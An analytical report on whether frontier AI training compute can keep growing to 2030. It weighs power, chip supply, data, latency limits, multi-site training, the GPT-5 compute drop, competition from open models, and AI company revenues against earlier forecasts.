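Epoch expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to training, it could put about 8 GW into one run. A single campus would probably reach only 1–5 GW, so an 8 GW run would need more than one.

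Grid delays are a bigger obstacle than the cost of generating electricity. New transmission lines take about ten years, new power plants in the US had recently waited five years on average for a connection, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years. Epoch estimated that even if developers paid for all the power plants themselves, power in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips.

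The main limits on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit, and the production of that high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, needed only about 5% of its capacity at the relevant level of technology to make the processors for the two million H100s expected in 2024. Packaging and memory production were growing fast enough for Epoch to project 30–100% more chips a year. Its median projection gave a single developer 100 million H100e for a training run, after allowing for rivals and inference. A run on trend would need only about 20 million. By the standard conversion, 20 million H100e would supply 2×10^29 FLOP in about 290 days at 16 bits, or half that time at 8 bits, so the 20 million figure also assumes a long run or low precision.

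Data was the most uncertain of the four constraints. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times the largest known training set. Under the Chinchilla recipe, 30 times the data goes with a model 30 times larger, which allows 900 times the compute, or 8×10^28 FLOP. That is less than half of what the trend requires. Epoch closed the gap with images and video, although it had little evidence that a model learns as much from these as from text. It excluded AI-generated text from the estimate. Generating enough of it might roughly double the compute a run needs, and nobody had yet demonstrated the method at that scale.

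Power would probably limit training runs first, followed by chips. On a logarithmic scale, 2×10^29 FLOP is in the middle of the range for power across several sites, which by itself suggests even odds rather than "likely". "Likely" is still defensible because Epoch counted only power that utilities and analysts were already forecasting, but it also depends on developers being able to train one model at several sites.

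### From 5 to 16 gigawatts

*International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI by an international expert panel set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 1–5 GW of power. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) raised the estimate to 4–16 GW.

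The new range comes from a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry. They estimate growth in power by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in energy efficiency and in run length. Runs had been getting 26–50% longer each year, but many already exceeded 100 days, and Epoch and EPRI expect the increase to slow to 10–20% a year because developers want to try new ideas quickly. Power therefore has to grow faster, multiplying by 2.2 to 2.9 each year. At the efficiency that Epoch's 2024 study assumed for 2030, 4–16 GW would run about 9 to 38 million H100e.

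These are forecasts of demand, and Epoch warned that supply might not keep up, especially at the upper end. Bengio and colleagues judge that the American build-out will likely support runs of around 10 GW, so electricity will probably not stop the growth of compute this decade. On chips they cite the 2024 study, so their agreement with Epoch is not independent evidence, although their report did go through outside review.

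A third estimate, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), assumes that the power demand of the leading machines keeps doubling every year, which would bring it to 9 GW in 2030. The paper describes 2 GW in 2028 as likely feasible, but predicts severe difficulties with permits and equipment for 9 GW on one site.

### Keeping the chips busy

A developer with enough power and chips still has to divide the work among the chips. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled how far the work can be divided before the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. They could not test this directly because an experiment would have required millions of GPUs.

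Nearly all the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n^3 multiplications, but the chip has to move only 3n^2 numbers, because it reads two matrices and writes one. That is n/3 multiplications for each number moved. An H100 working at 8 bits can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one number to or from its main memory, so n has to be at least about 900 to keep the chip busy.

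If eight chips share the job, each takes a block half as long in every dimension. Each chip does an eighth of the multiplications but moves a quarter of the numbers, so it moves twice as much data per multiplication. With enough chips, the blocks get so small that the processors sit idle until data arrives from memory. The network between the chips causes the same problem, usually sooner, because it is slower than the memory.

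Larger matrices would help, and developers can get them by making the model's layers wider or by processing more tokens in each batch. A batch is the text that the model processes between two adjustments of its parameters. A bigger batch gives a more precise estimate of the best adjustment, but beyond a critical size the extra precision helps little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their baseline that this critical size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so ten times the compute allows a batch only about 1.5 times as large.

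They found that in a three-month run on H100s, in servers of eight connected by a standard high-speed network, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can achieve at about 2×10^28 FLOP. This is almost exactly the size of the GPT-6 that Riché and Alexander forecast. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token can reach 7×10^28 FLOP before utilisation drops this far. Larger runs remain possible, but they need more chips than the standard conversion suggests. Faster networks already on sale in 2024 would raise the threshold to about 10^30 FLOP, so a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need the better network but no new invention.

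At around 10^31 FLOP, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reach a limit that extra chips can't move. A model's layers have to do their work in order, and so do its batches. The calculation for a 90-day run goes as follows:

1. The model has 100 layers. Each batch passes through a layer in four successive matrix multiplications, and each of these takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. A batch therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, no matter how many chips share it.
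2. In 90 days there is time for 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens each, the model can train on 8.6×10^15 tokens.
3. At 20 tokens per parameter, this suits a model with 430 trillion parameters. The formula 6ND gives 2×10^31 FLOP.

A run twice as long could process twice as many tokens and train a model twice as large, so the limit would rise fourfold. The limit depends just as strongly on the batch size and the delay per multiplication, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it reliable only to within one or two orders of magnitude. They estimate that hardware similar to today's could reduce delays about tenfold at most. Bigger batches might help far more. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the best batch size grows with roughly the cube root of compute. If so, utilisation would not fall until about 3×10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider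 this optimistic.

The latency limit matters little for 2030, because even 10^31 FLOP is 50 times the run that Epoch considered feasible. Funding would run out before latency became a constraint, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would already cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### One run at several sites

The sites in a multi-site run can all belong to one organisation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) contrasts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained at many sites under its own control, with INTELLECT-1, which many separate contributors trained. Forecasts of runs on millions of chips concern runs controlled by one organisation.

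Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch to compute gradients, the proposed adjustments to the parameters. The sites then exchange and average their gradients, so that all the copies change in the same way. This exchange happens only once per batch, which makes distance tolerable. Epoch considered an 11,000 km loop of fibre connecting the main American data centres. Each exchange requires two trips around the loop, which take 110 milliseconds in total, so 240 million exchanges would fit in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, the delay would allow runs of up to 6×10^31 FLOP.

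The volume of data is harder to manage. In Epoch's example, one of the fastest network switches of 2024 takes about 5 seconds to exchange the gradients of a model with 16 trillion parameters. That delay limits a 300-day run to 3×10^28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches on each link, and switches are getting faster. Epoch expected links in 2030 to allow runs of between 3×10^29 and 2×10^31 FLOP.

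Nesov, who had pointed Riché to multi-site training, later worked through a similar case for 2028. A 2 GW system built from Nvidia's Rubin chips would fill about 9,000 racks. In four months at 30% utilisation, it could perform 8×10^28 operations at 4 bits, which count for less than 16-bit FLOP. He estimated the connection it would need if its chips were at different sites:

1. The parameters of a suitable model take up 80 terabytes, and so do its gradients if they have the same precision.
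2. A rack processes a sequence of 32,000 tokens in 2.7 seconds. With one sequence per rack, the batch is 300 million tokens.
3. Sending 80 terabytes in 2.7 seconds takes 240 terabits per second. More precise gradients would raise this to 500–2,000.
4. A pair of optical fibres carries 30–70 terabits per second, so the link needs between 4 and 70 pairs.

Overland cables contain hundreds of fibre pairs, so there is enough fibre in principle, but a company without older data centres nearby may struggle to get it at short notice. If the exchange between data centres takes as long as the computation and the chips wait for it, utilisation falls by half. A larger batch would reduce this loss, but 300 million tokens is already nearly 20 times the 16 million that Meta used for most of Llama 3.1 405B. As inside a single data centre, the size of a useful batch may be a tighter limit than the cables.

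Developers seem to be preparing for training runs that span several data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who put Microsoft's contracts for fibre between its data centres at over $10 billion. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. That seems plausible, since a single large site doesn't need to exchange data with others, and developers can choose one as long as the local grid can power it.

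### The nine-month limit

Developers can also get more training compute by using the same chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 per year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5).

A developer who wants to release a model on a given date has to start a longer run earlier, with older chips and older algorithms. Epoch assumes that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 3. Together, each dollar of training achieves 4.05 times as much after a year's wait. For a run lasting T years, the result is therefore proportional to

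> T / 4.05^T

The numerator grows because a longer run does more work, and the denominator grows because each operation is worth less the earlier the run starts. The ratio peaks at T = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which is Epoch's estimate of 8.6 months. The interval around that estimate is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If runs keep lengthening at their past rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029).

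The peak is flat, however. By the same formula, a run of six months achieves 94% of the maximum, and one of 100 days achieves 71%. Going from 100 days to 8.6 months takes 2.6 times the chip time but improves the result by a factor of only 1.4. A developer who is in a hurry or wants the chips for something else has good reason to stop well before nine months. The EPRI paper's forecast that run lengths will soon grow only 10–20% a year fits this better than a forecast of steady growth up to a fixed limit.

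The formula also assumes that a developer can't improve a run once it has started, which is only partly true. Epoch believes developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run, so it left growing budgets out of the calculation.

While training runs still lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, increasing compute fivefold each year takes about 2.5 times as many chips each year. Once runs stop getting longer, it takes about 3.5 times as many. The difference compounds, so if runs stopped lengthening in 2027, a run in 2030 would need 2.7 times as many chips as it would if they had kept lengthening.

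### Filling the gap

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training roughly doubles the speed, so it could replace about two years of growth in run length, which also yields a factor of about two. But a developer can make this switch only once, and some already have. Epoch's 2024 study mentions Inflection-2, which was trained at 8 bits, and assumed that everyone would have switched by 2030. Nesov's 4-bit run would at least double the speed again, provided that training at such low precision works as well.

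Multi-site training lets a developer use more of its own chips on one model, but it does not add to the world's supply. The gain depends on the share of its chips the developer was already using. According to Epoch AI, the electricity used for AI is split about equally among training, experiments and inference. A developer that used a third of its computing power on one run could at most triple that run's computing power, by stopping everything else. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5 times a year, half the rate that the training trend requires, so a developer whose stock grew at that pace would have to double its largest run's share every year. Starting from a third, the run would need all of the developer's chips after about a year and a half.

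A developer that had been training at one small site among many could keep going for longer. But both remedies only delay the point where the number of chips has to grow about 3.5 times a year. Faster construction would not have this drawback, so it matters how quickly companies can build.

### Longer lead times

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that as projects get bigger, the time between planning a project and deploying the model will grow. They also argued that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows whether it would earn its money back. Investors will instead pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next step.

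| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

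From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time. They put OpenAI's stock of compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the added lead times would delay this until about 2035. The estimate is rough, and the article is not quite consistent about it, since they later imply eight months per tenfold increase and consider four months plausible.

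The argument applies to all the compute a developer owns, so its effect on training runs would come later. Edelman and Ho think training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years if developers used a larger share of their chips for training. This is close to the year and a half calculated above.

Edelman and Ho accept that several developments could shrink the effect, but do not expect them to remove it. Builders can sometimes go much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual year or two, and a government that treated AI as a national project could speed up construction further. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and robots and AI systems might eventually shorten the work itself. Investors might also find earlier signs of what a model will earn, such as better benchmarks, instead of waiting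 for deployment.

The reply about waiting is the strongest. Long construction times delay each site, but they don't slow the rate of growth if companies start the next, larger site before the last one opens. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investments while the returns are still uncertain, so at least some investors are not waiting. They could still become more cautious at a trillion dollars, when a mistake would cost far more.

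Epoch AI currently estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, near the lower end of the range in the table. The estimate runs from the first clearing of land, seen in satellite images or permits, until the campus has 1 GW of power. It excludes earlier planning and financing, and some of the completion dates are projections. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*, from August 2026, gives about 18 months from land clearing to completion for the median American project. If the two figures are comparable, building at gigawatt scale adds only about seven months.

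Equipment supply and grid connections look worse than they did in 2024. The large transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take more than three years to arrive on average, according to Business Report, while Epoch had assumed two years at most for transformers. Developers of about 600 GW of proposed American data centres are still looking for electricity, and some also face local moratoriums. One research firm expected 37 GW to open in 2027, but by early August 2026 builders had not begun clearing land for 20 GW of it. Construction takes a median of 18 months, so most of that 20 GW will be late.

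*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the same question, bases its prediction of a slowdown on cost rather than lead times. It calculates that a training system on trend would cost $140 billion in 2028, which it considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it predicts nobody will pay unless AI has become much more useful by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. By the essay's estimate, growth would fall from 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take another 22 years.

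## GPT-5 and the effect of competition on training compute, 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Every earlier GPT had taken more training compute than the one before, and forecasters in 2024 had extended that pattern to GPT-6. OpenAI broke the pattern while its training runs were still far below the limits Epoch had calculated for power and chip production. It had found a way to improve its models with less compute, and competition left it little time to try a larger training run.

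### GPT-4.5, the larger run

Forecasters had expected a training run like GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as the company's largest and as a test of more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team trained across several.

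Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the geometric means of those ranges give about 2.7×10^26 FLOP, equivalent to 77,000 H100e running for 100 days and 13 times GPT-4's training compute. Under the original Chinchilla constants, a 13-fold increase in compute removes a third of the reducible loss but only about 2% of the total loss.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, scoring 71% against 54% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason step by step, scored 80% in OpenAI's own results. It also beat GPT-4.5 on a mathematics competition (87% to 37%) and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (61% to 38%).

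According to TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025), OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o and might not stay available to software developers. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* admits that the benefits of this round of scaling were not obvious, though its writer had expected them to be. The most damaging comparison was probably in coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

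### Why GPT-5 took less

Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. Developers had typically used about a hundredth as much compute for it as for pretraining. Around September 2024 they found a way to use much more, by having the model work through problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct ones. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. While post-training was 1% of the total, tripling it added only 2% to the cost of a run, whereas tripling pretraining nearly tripled the cost.

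By the same estimate, the new methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a model built with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one built with older methods for $200 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is rough, since it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how GPT-5 could use less training compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and gained from both the larger model and the better training. Epoch argues that OpenAI didn't have time. A large model takes longer to work through the practice problems, each new method needs testing, and good problems take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a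 smaller model.

OpenAI was also short of chips. You estimates that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 286,000 H100e, so it would have taken more than half of OpenAI's GPUs away from users and experiments. You told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible".

The table compares several models by training compute and score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Both figures come from Epoch AI, except for GPT-4.5's compute, which is the midpoint calculated above.

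| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e for 100 days | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 5,700 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.7×10^26 | 77,000 | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 140,000 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 19,000 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 1,700 | 148 |

Epoch labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the error ranges of the last three scores overlap, so their true order could differ. The differences in compute are much larger than these uncertainties. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and it scored no better than either.

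A hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4 would have needed 570,000 H100e, and GPT-5 needed about 3% of that. GPT-5 was still a new generation in capability. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The saving is smaller if the count includes all the compute used to develop the model. OpenAI's spending on experiments was growing, and a developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one. Epoch leaves open whether the small model's total should then include the compute that went into the large one.

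### Why Epoch expected GPT-6 to be larger

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because post-training would not keep using so little compute. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight. Tripling it would then double the compute for the whole run, and the next tripling would add even more. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips.

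Epoch was less sure that there would be enough practice problems and good pretraining data. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

The prediction assumes that GPT-5's saving in training compute was a one-off, which seems right for post-training. But the best models had already lagged the compute trend for some time. Most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied it by 56 by the end of that period. The largest runs stayed closer to the trend, but they did not clearly produce the best models. A forecast of the largest run is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a developer needs to stay competitive.

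### How long a lead lasts

A developer that pays for a very large run hopes to sell something its rivals can't match, but it now has little time to do so. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has held first place for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. Some of those changes may have been between two models from the same company, in which case the company kept its lead.

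Open-weight models put the most pressure on prices, because their developers publish the parameters and any company with suitable chips can run them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

Open models probably lag further behind on the work that customers pay most for. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4–6 months on public test questions and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The analysis suggests that the lag on real tasks is longer still, but notes that faulty hosting of open models may have lowered some of the private scores. On hacking tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months as of October 2026.

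Followers catch up partly by copying. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference. Many Chinese companies face this problem because they are short of advanced chips. Ideas spread quickly, but leaders also learn from followers, and a follower that learns of a new method still needs months to train a model with it.

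Ho considers distillation, training on the outputs of a stronger model, the most effective shortcut. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with only about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The method works less well for small models. On GPQA, R1 scored 72%, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62% and 34%, respectively. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several-fold but less than tenfold. The follower also needs access to a stronger model, and the leader can keep its best model private.

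Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say they think the latest Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They say nobody had used R1 for valuable work a year and a half earlier.

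### Meek models

A more general argument for the brake comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They expect even a developer whose spending grows exponentially to end up with little advantage over one whose spending never grows. Their example of the second is a "meek" developer with a permanent budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Both developers follow a version of the Chinchilla law:

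> L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

The model has three growth rates:

- Each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year.
- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much every year.
- The leader's spending grows 3.57 times a year, which is the historical fivefold growth in compute divided by 1.4.

The meek developer benefits from the first two rates, so its effective compute grows 3.9 times a year. The leader benefits from all three and grows 14 times a year. If both start with C₀, the difference between their losses after t years is

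> 1070 × C₀^−0.155 × (3.92^−0.155t − 14^−0.155t)

At these rates, the difference grows from zero to a peak of about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then shrinks, because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the meek developer still has plenty. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader is then spending about 340,000 times as much.

Whether 0.09 is a small advantage in loss depends on what it does for users. It is nearly twice the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher, which showed clearly in their MMLU scores. Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into MMLU scores and find that the leader's advantage rises and falls in the same way. But the advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row. Much of what businesses now buy, such as software written by AI agents, consists of long tasks like these.

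By the same formula, the time to the peak does not depend on the starting budget, so even a company that froze its spending at GPT-4.5's level would fall further behind for 3.3 years before it began to catch up. The difference would peak at only about 0.02, but customers can leave within months. The model is a reason to expect small rewards from very large runs in the long term, but it offers little evidence that a company could safely stop this year.

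It also assumes that everyone gets better algorithms immediately and for free, whereas Ho's account suggests a delay. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from generated data, because these models no longer only imitate human text. This kind of training made GPT-5 possible. A small difference in skill can also decide who wins in direct competition.

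The evidence is mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when models were compared by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

A user with a fixed budget per token can run a model an estimated nine times larger each year. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model nine times larger corresponds to 81 times the training compute, and better training algorithms raise that to about 230 times. This is far faster than the leader's 14-fold annual growth, so users soon reach the best model available, which explains the price result. Further progress for users then depends on large training runs continuing, but cheap access reduces what the best model's developer can charge.

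### Revenue and the next run

Competition has also pushed spending up. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that AI companies can lose money while each of their models makes a profit.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion the next year. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the company spends $3.5 billion on the successor that year and loses $1.5 billion, even though the first model earned twice its cost. To pay for each new run out of earnings, the company would need every model to earn 3.5 times its training cost; otherwise, investors have to cover the difference.

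In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI took in $6 billion and spent $4 billion on running its models during the four months from August to December 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. The resulting gross profit of $2 billion fell well short of the $5 billion or so that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the release. At the same monthly profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn that back, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

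The final training run was a small part of the $5 billion. At $2 per H100-hour, the going rate in Epoch's estimates, the run's 6.6×10^25 FLOP cost about $90 million, or less than a week of gross profit. Most of the rest went to experiments, staff and other models.

Revenue has kept up with the cost of training so far:

| | Earlier | Later | Growth in a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of frontier training runs | – | – | 3.5 times | Epoch AI's estimate |
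| OpenAI's revenue | $4 billion (2024) | $13.1 billion (2025) | 3.3 times | Press reports, unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.16 billion (first half of 2025) | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) | 14 times | Share prospectus |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion (first half of 2025) | $8.95 billion (first half of 2026) | 3.8 times | Share prospectus |

The OpenAI figures come from journalists' reports, partly based on documents the company had shown investors. Anthropic's come from its October 2026 prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Half-year figures in a prospectus are usually unaudited, but the company is legally liable for them.

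Anthropic's spending on compute, which covers serving customers as well as training, grew at about the same rate as frontier training costs. As a share of revenue, it fell from 201% to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while open models were only months behind. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument that competition slows the growth of training compute, in which cheap rivals take away the leader's income.

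Growth at that pace cannot last, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) notes that Anthropic warns of a decline in its prospectus. A slowdown would not immediately make single training runs unaffordable. Grok 4's run cost about $500 million, equal to 4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Starting from that share, if revenue only doubled each year while training costs grew 3.5 times, it would take nearly six years for one run to cost as much as a year's revenue.

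Long contracts make it harder for AI companies to slow down. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by the Indian Express, though some of the agreements are conditional. That is about $80 billion a year, while its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at $46 billion a year. A company that has committed to paying for chips saves little by leaving them idle, so if customers use less than it expected, a larger training run becomes easier to justify.

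### When a developer would skip a larger run

A larger training run is worthwhile if the extra profit it brings before rivals catch up exceeds its cost. A run of 2×10^27 FLOP, the hundredfold increase over GPT-4 that OpenAI did not make with GPT-5, would cost about $2.7 billion at $2 per H100-hour. To recover that, it would have to add about $0.7 billion a month to gross profit if its lead lasted four months, or $0.3 billion a month if it lasted nine.

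OpenAI's gross profit in late 2025 was about $0.5 billion a month. To pay for itself, the larger run would have had to raise that by 140% if its lead lasted four months, or by about 60% if it lasted nine. Post-training offered a better model for far less money, so skipping the run made commercial sense even with a nine-month lead.

The same run is easier to justify for a company of Anthropic's size in mid-2026 because of revenue growth, even if rivals catch up just as fast. Anthropic had projected a gross margin of about 40% in December 2025. If that margin still held, its second-quarter revenue would give a gross profit of roughly $1.5 billion a month, and the run would have to add 45% or 20% to that.

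These percentages also apply to losses. A developer that expects to lose 45% of its gross profit for four months by falling behind should pay for the run even if it wins no new customers. If every developer skipped the run, they would all save the money and probably keep their customers. But each would gain by being the only one to go ahead, and none can be sure the others will hold back. GPT-5 is consistent with this, because OpenAI skipped a larger run and still got a better model.

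A run of 2×10^28 FLOP, about the size that Riché and Alexander forecast for GPT-6, would cost ten times as much at the same prices. To recover that cost over four months, the run would have to add or protect 4.5 times the gross profit of a company like Anthropic in mid-2026. Over nine months, it would have to add or protect twice that company's gross profit. A developer that falls behind can lose at most all of its profit, so the fear of falling behind would justify such a run only if customers who left stayed away for well over a year. Otherwise the developer or its investors would have to expect the larger model to bring in a great deal of new business.

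## The clusters built by late 2026, set against the forecasts

The largest known AI data centre of late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX. In November 2026 Epoch AI put its capacity at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. A run of 2×10^28 FLOP would occupy the whole site for just over a year. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, enough to finish the same run in about five months.

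### Colossus 2 and Hyperion

Aschenbrenner projected that the largest cluster in 2026 would have one million H100e and draw 1 GW. Colossus 2 has 50% more computing power than that, and Epoch describes the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt. If the largest cluster had grown from his 2022 figure of 10,000 H100e at 2.5 times a year, the rate measured for leading AI supercomputers, it would have reached only 390,000 H100e by 2026. Colossus 2 is nearly four times that size, which implies growth of about 3.5 times a year, slightly faster than the 3.2 times a year he used.

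Hyperion is harder to score because Aschenbrenner projected 10 million H100e for 2028, and January is only the start of that year. His growth rate gives 3.2 million by January 2028 if his one million was for the end of 2026, or 5.6 million if it was for the middle of 2026, and Hyperion's 3.7 million is between the two. However, from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the largest site grows only about 2.2 times a year. At that pace, the first site with 10 million H100e would open in spring 2029, a few months late, unless another company builds a bigger one first.

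These figures are not counts of physical chips. If Colossus 2 contained only B200s, it would have about 670,000 of them, well short of the million GPUs Musk had announced for the first Colossus. Epoch AI's chip sales data give both the number of units and their H100e, which shows how much the computing power of "a million chips" can vary. The last row uses shipments reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

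| One million of these chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| Google TPU v5e | 200,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 320,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 670,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 million |
| Google TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 million |

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the sales data compare chips by their 8-bit speed, whereas the standard conversion uses 16-bit speed. Both methods give the same result for chips like the B200, which, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

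Broadcom's chief executive had said that three customers were each planning a cluster of one million chips for 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, which together have more computing power than Colossus 2, so it can evidently make enough chips for such a cluster. It is still unknown whether any customer will connect a million of them in one network.

### The largest training runs

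The size of a site is a poor guide to the size of a training run. A site's owner may not be its user. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus, about 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with many sites may also use only a small part of its chips for one model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024. GPT-5's training compute would have occupied about 5% of them for 100 days.

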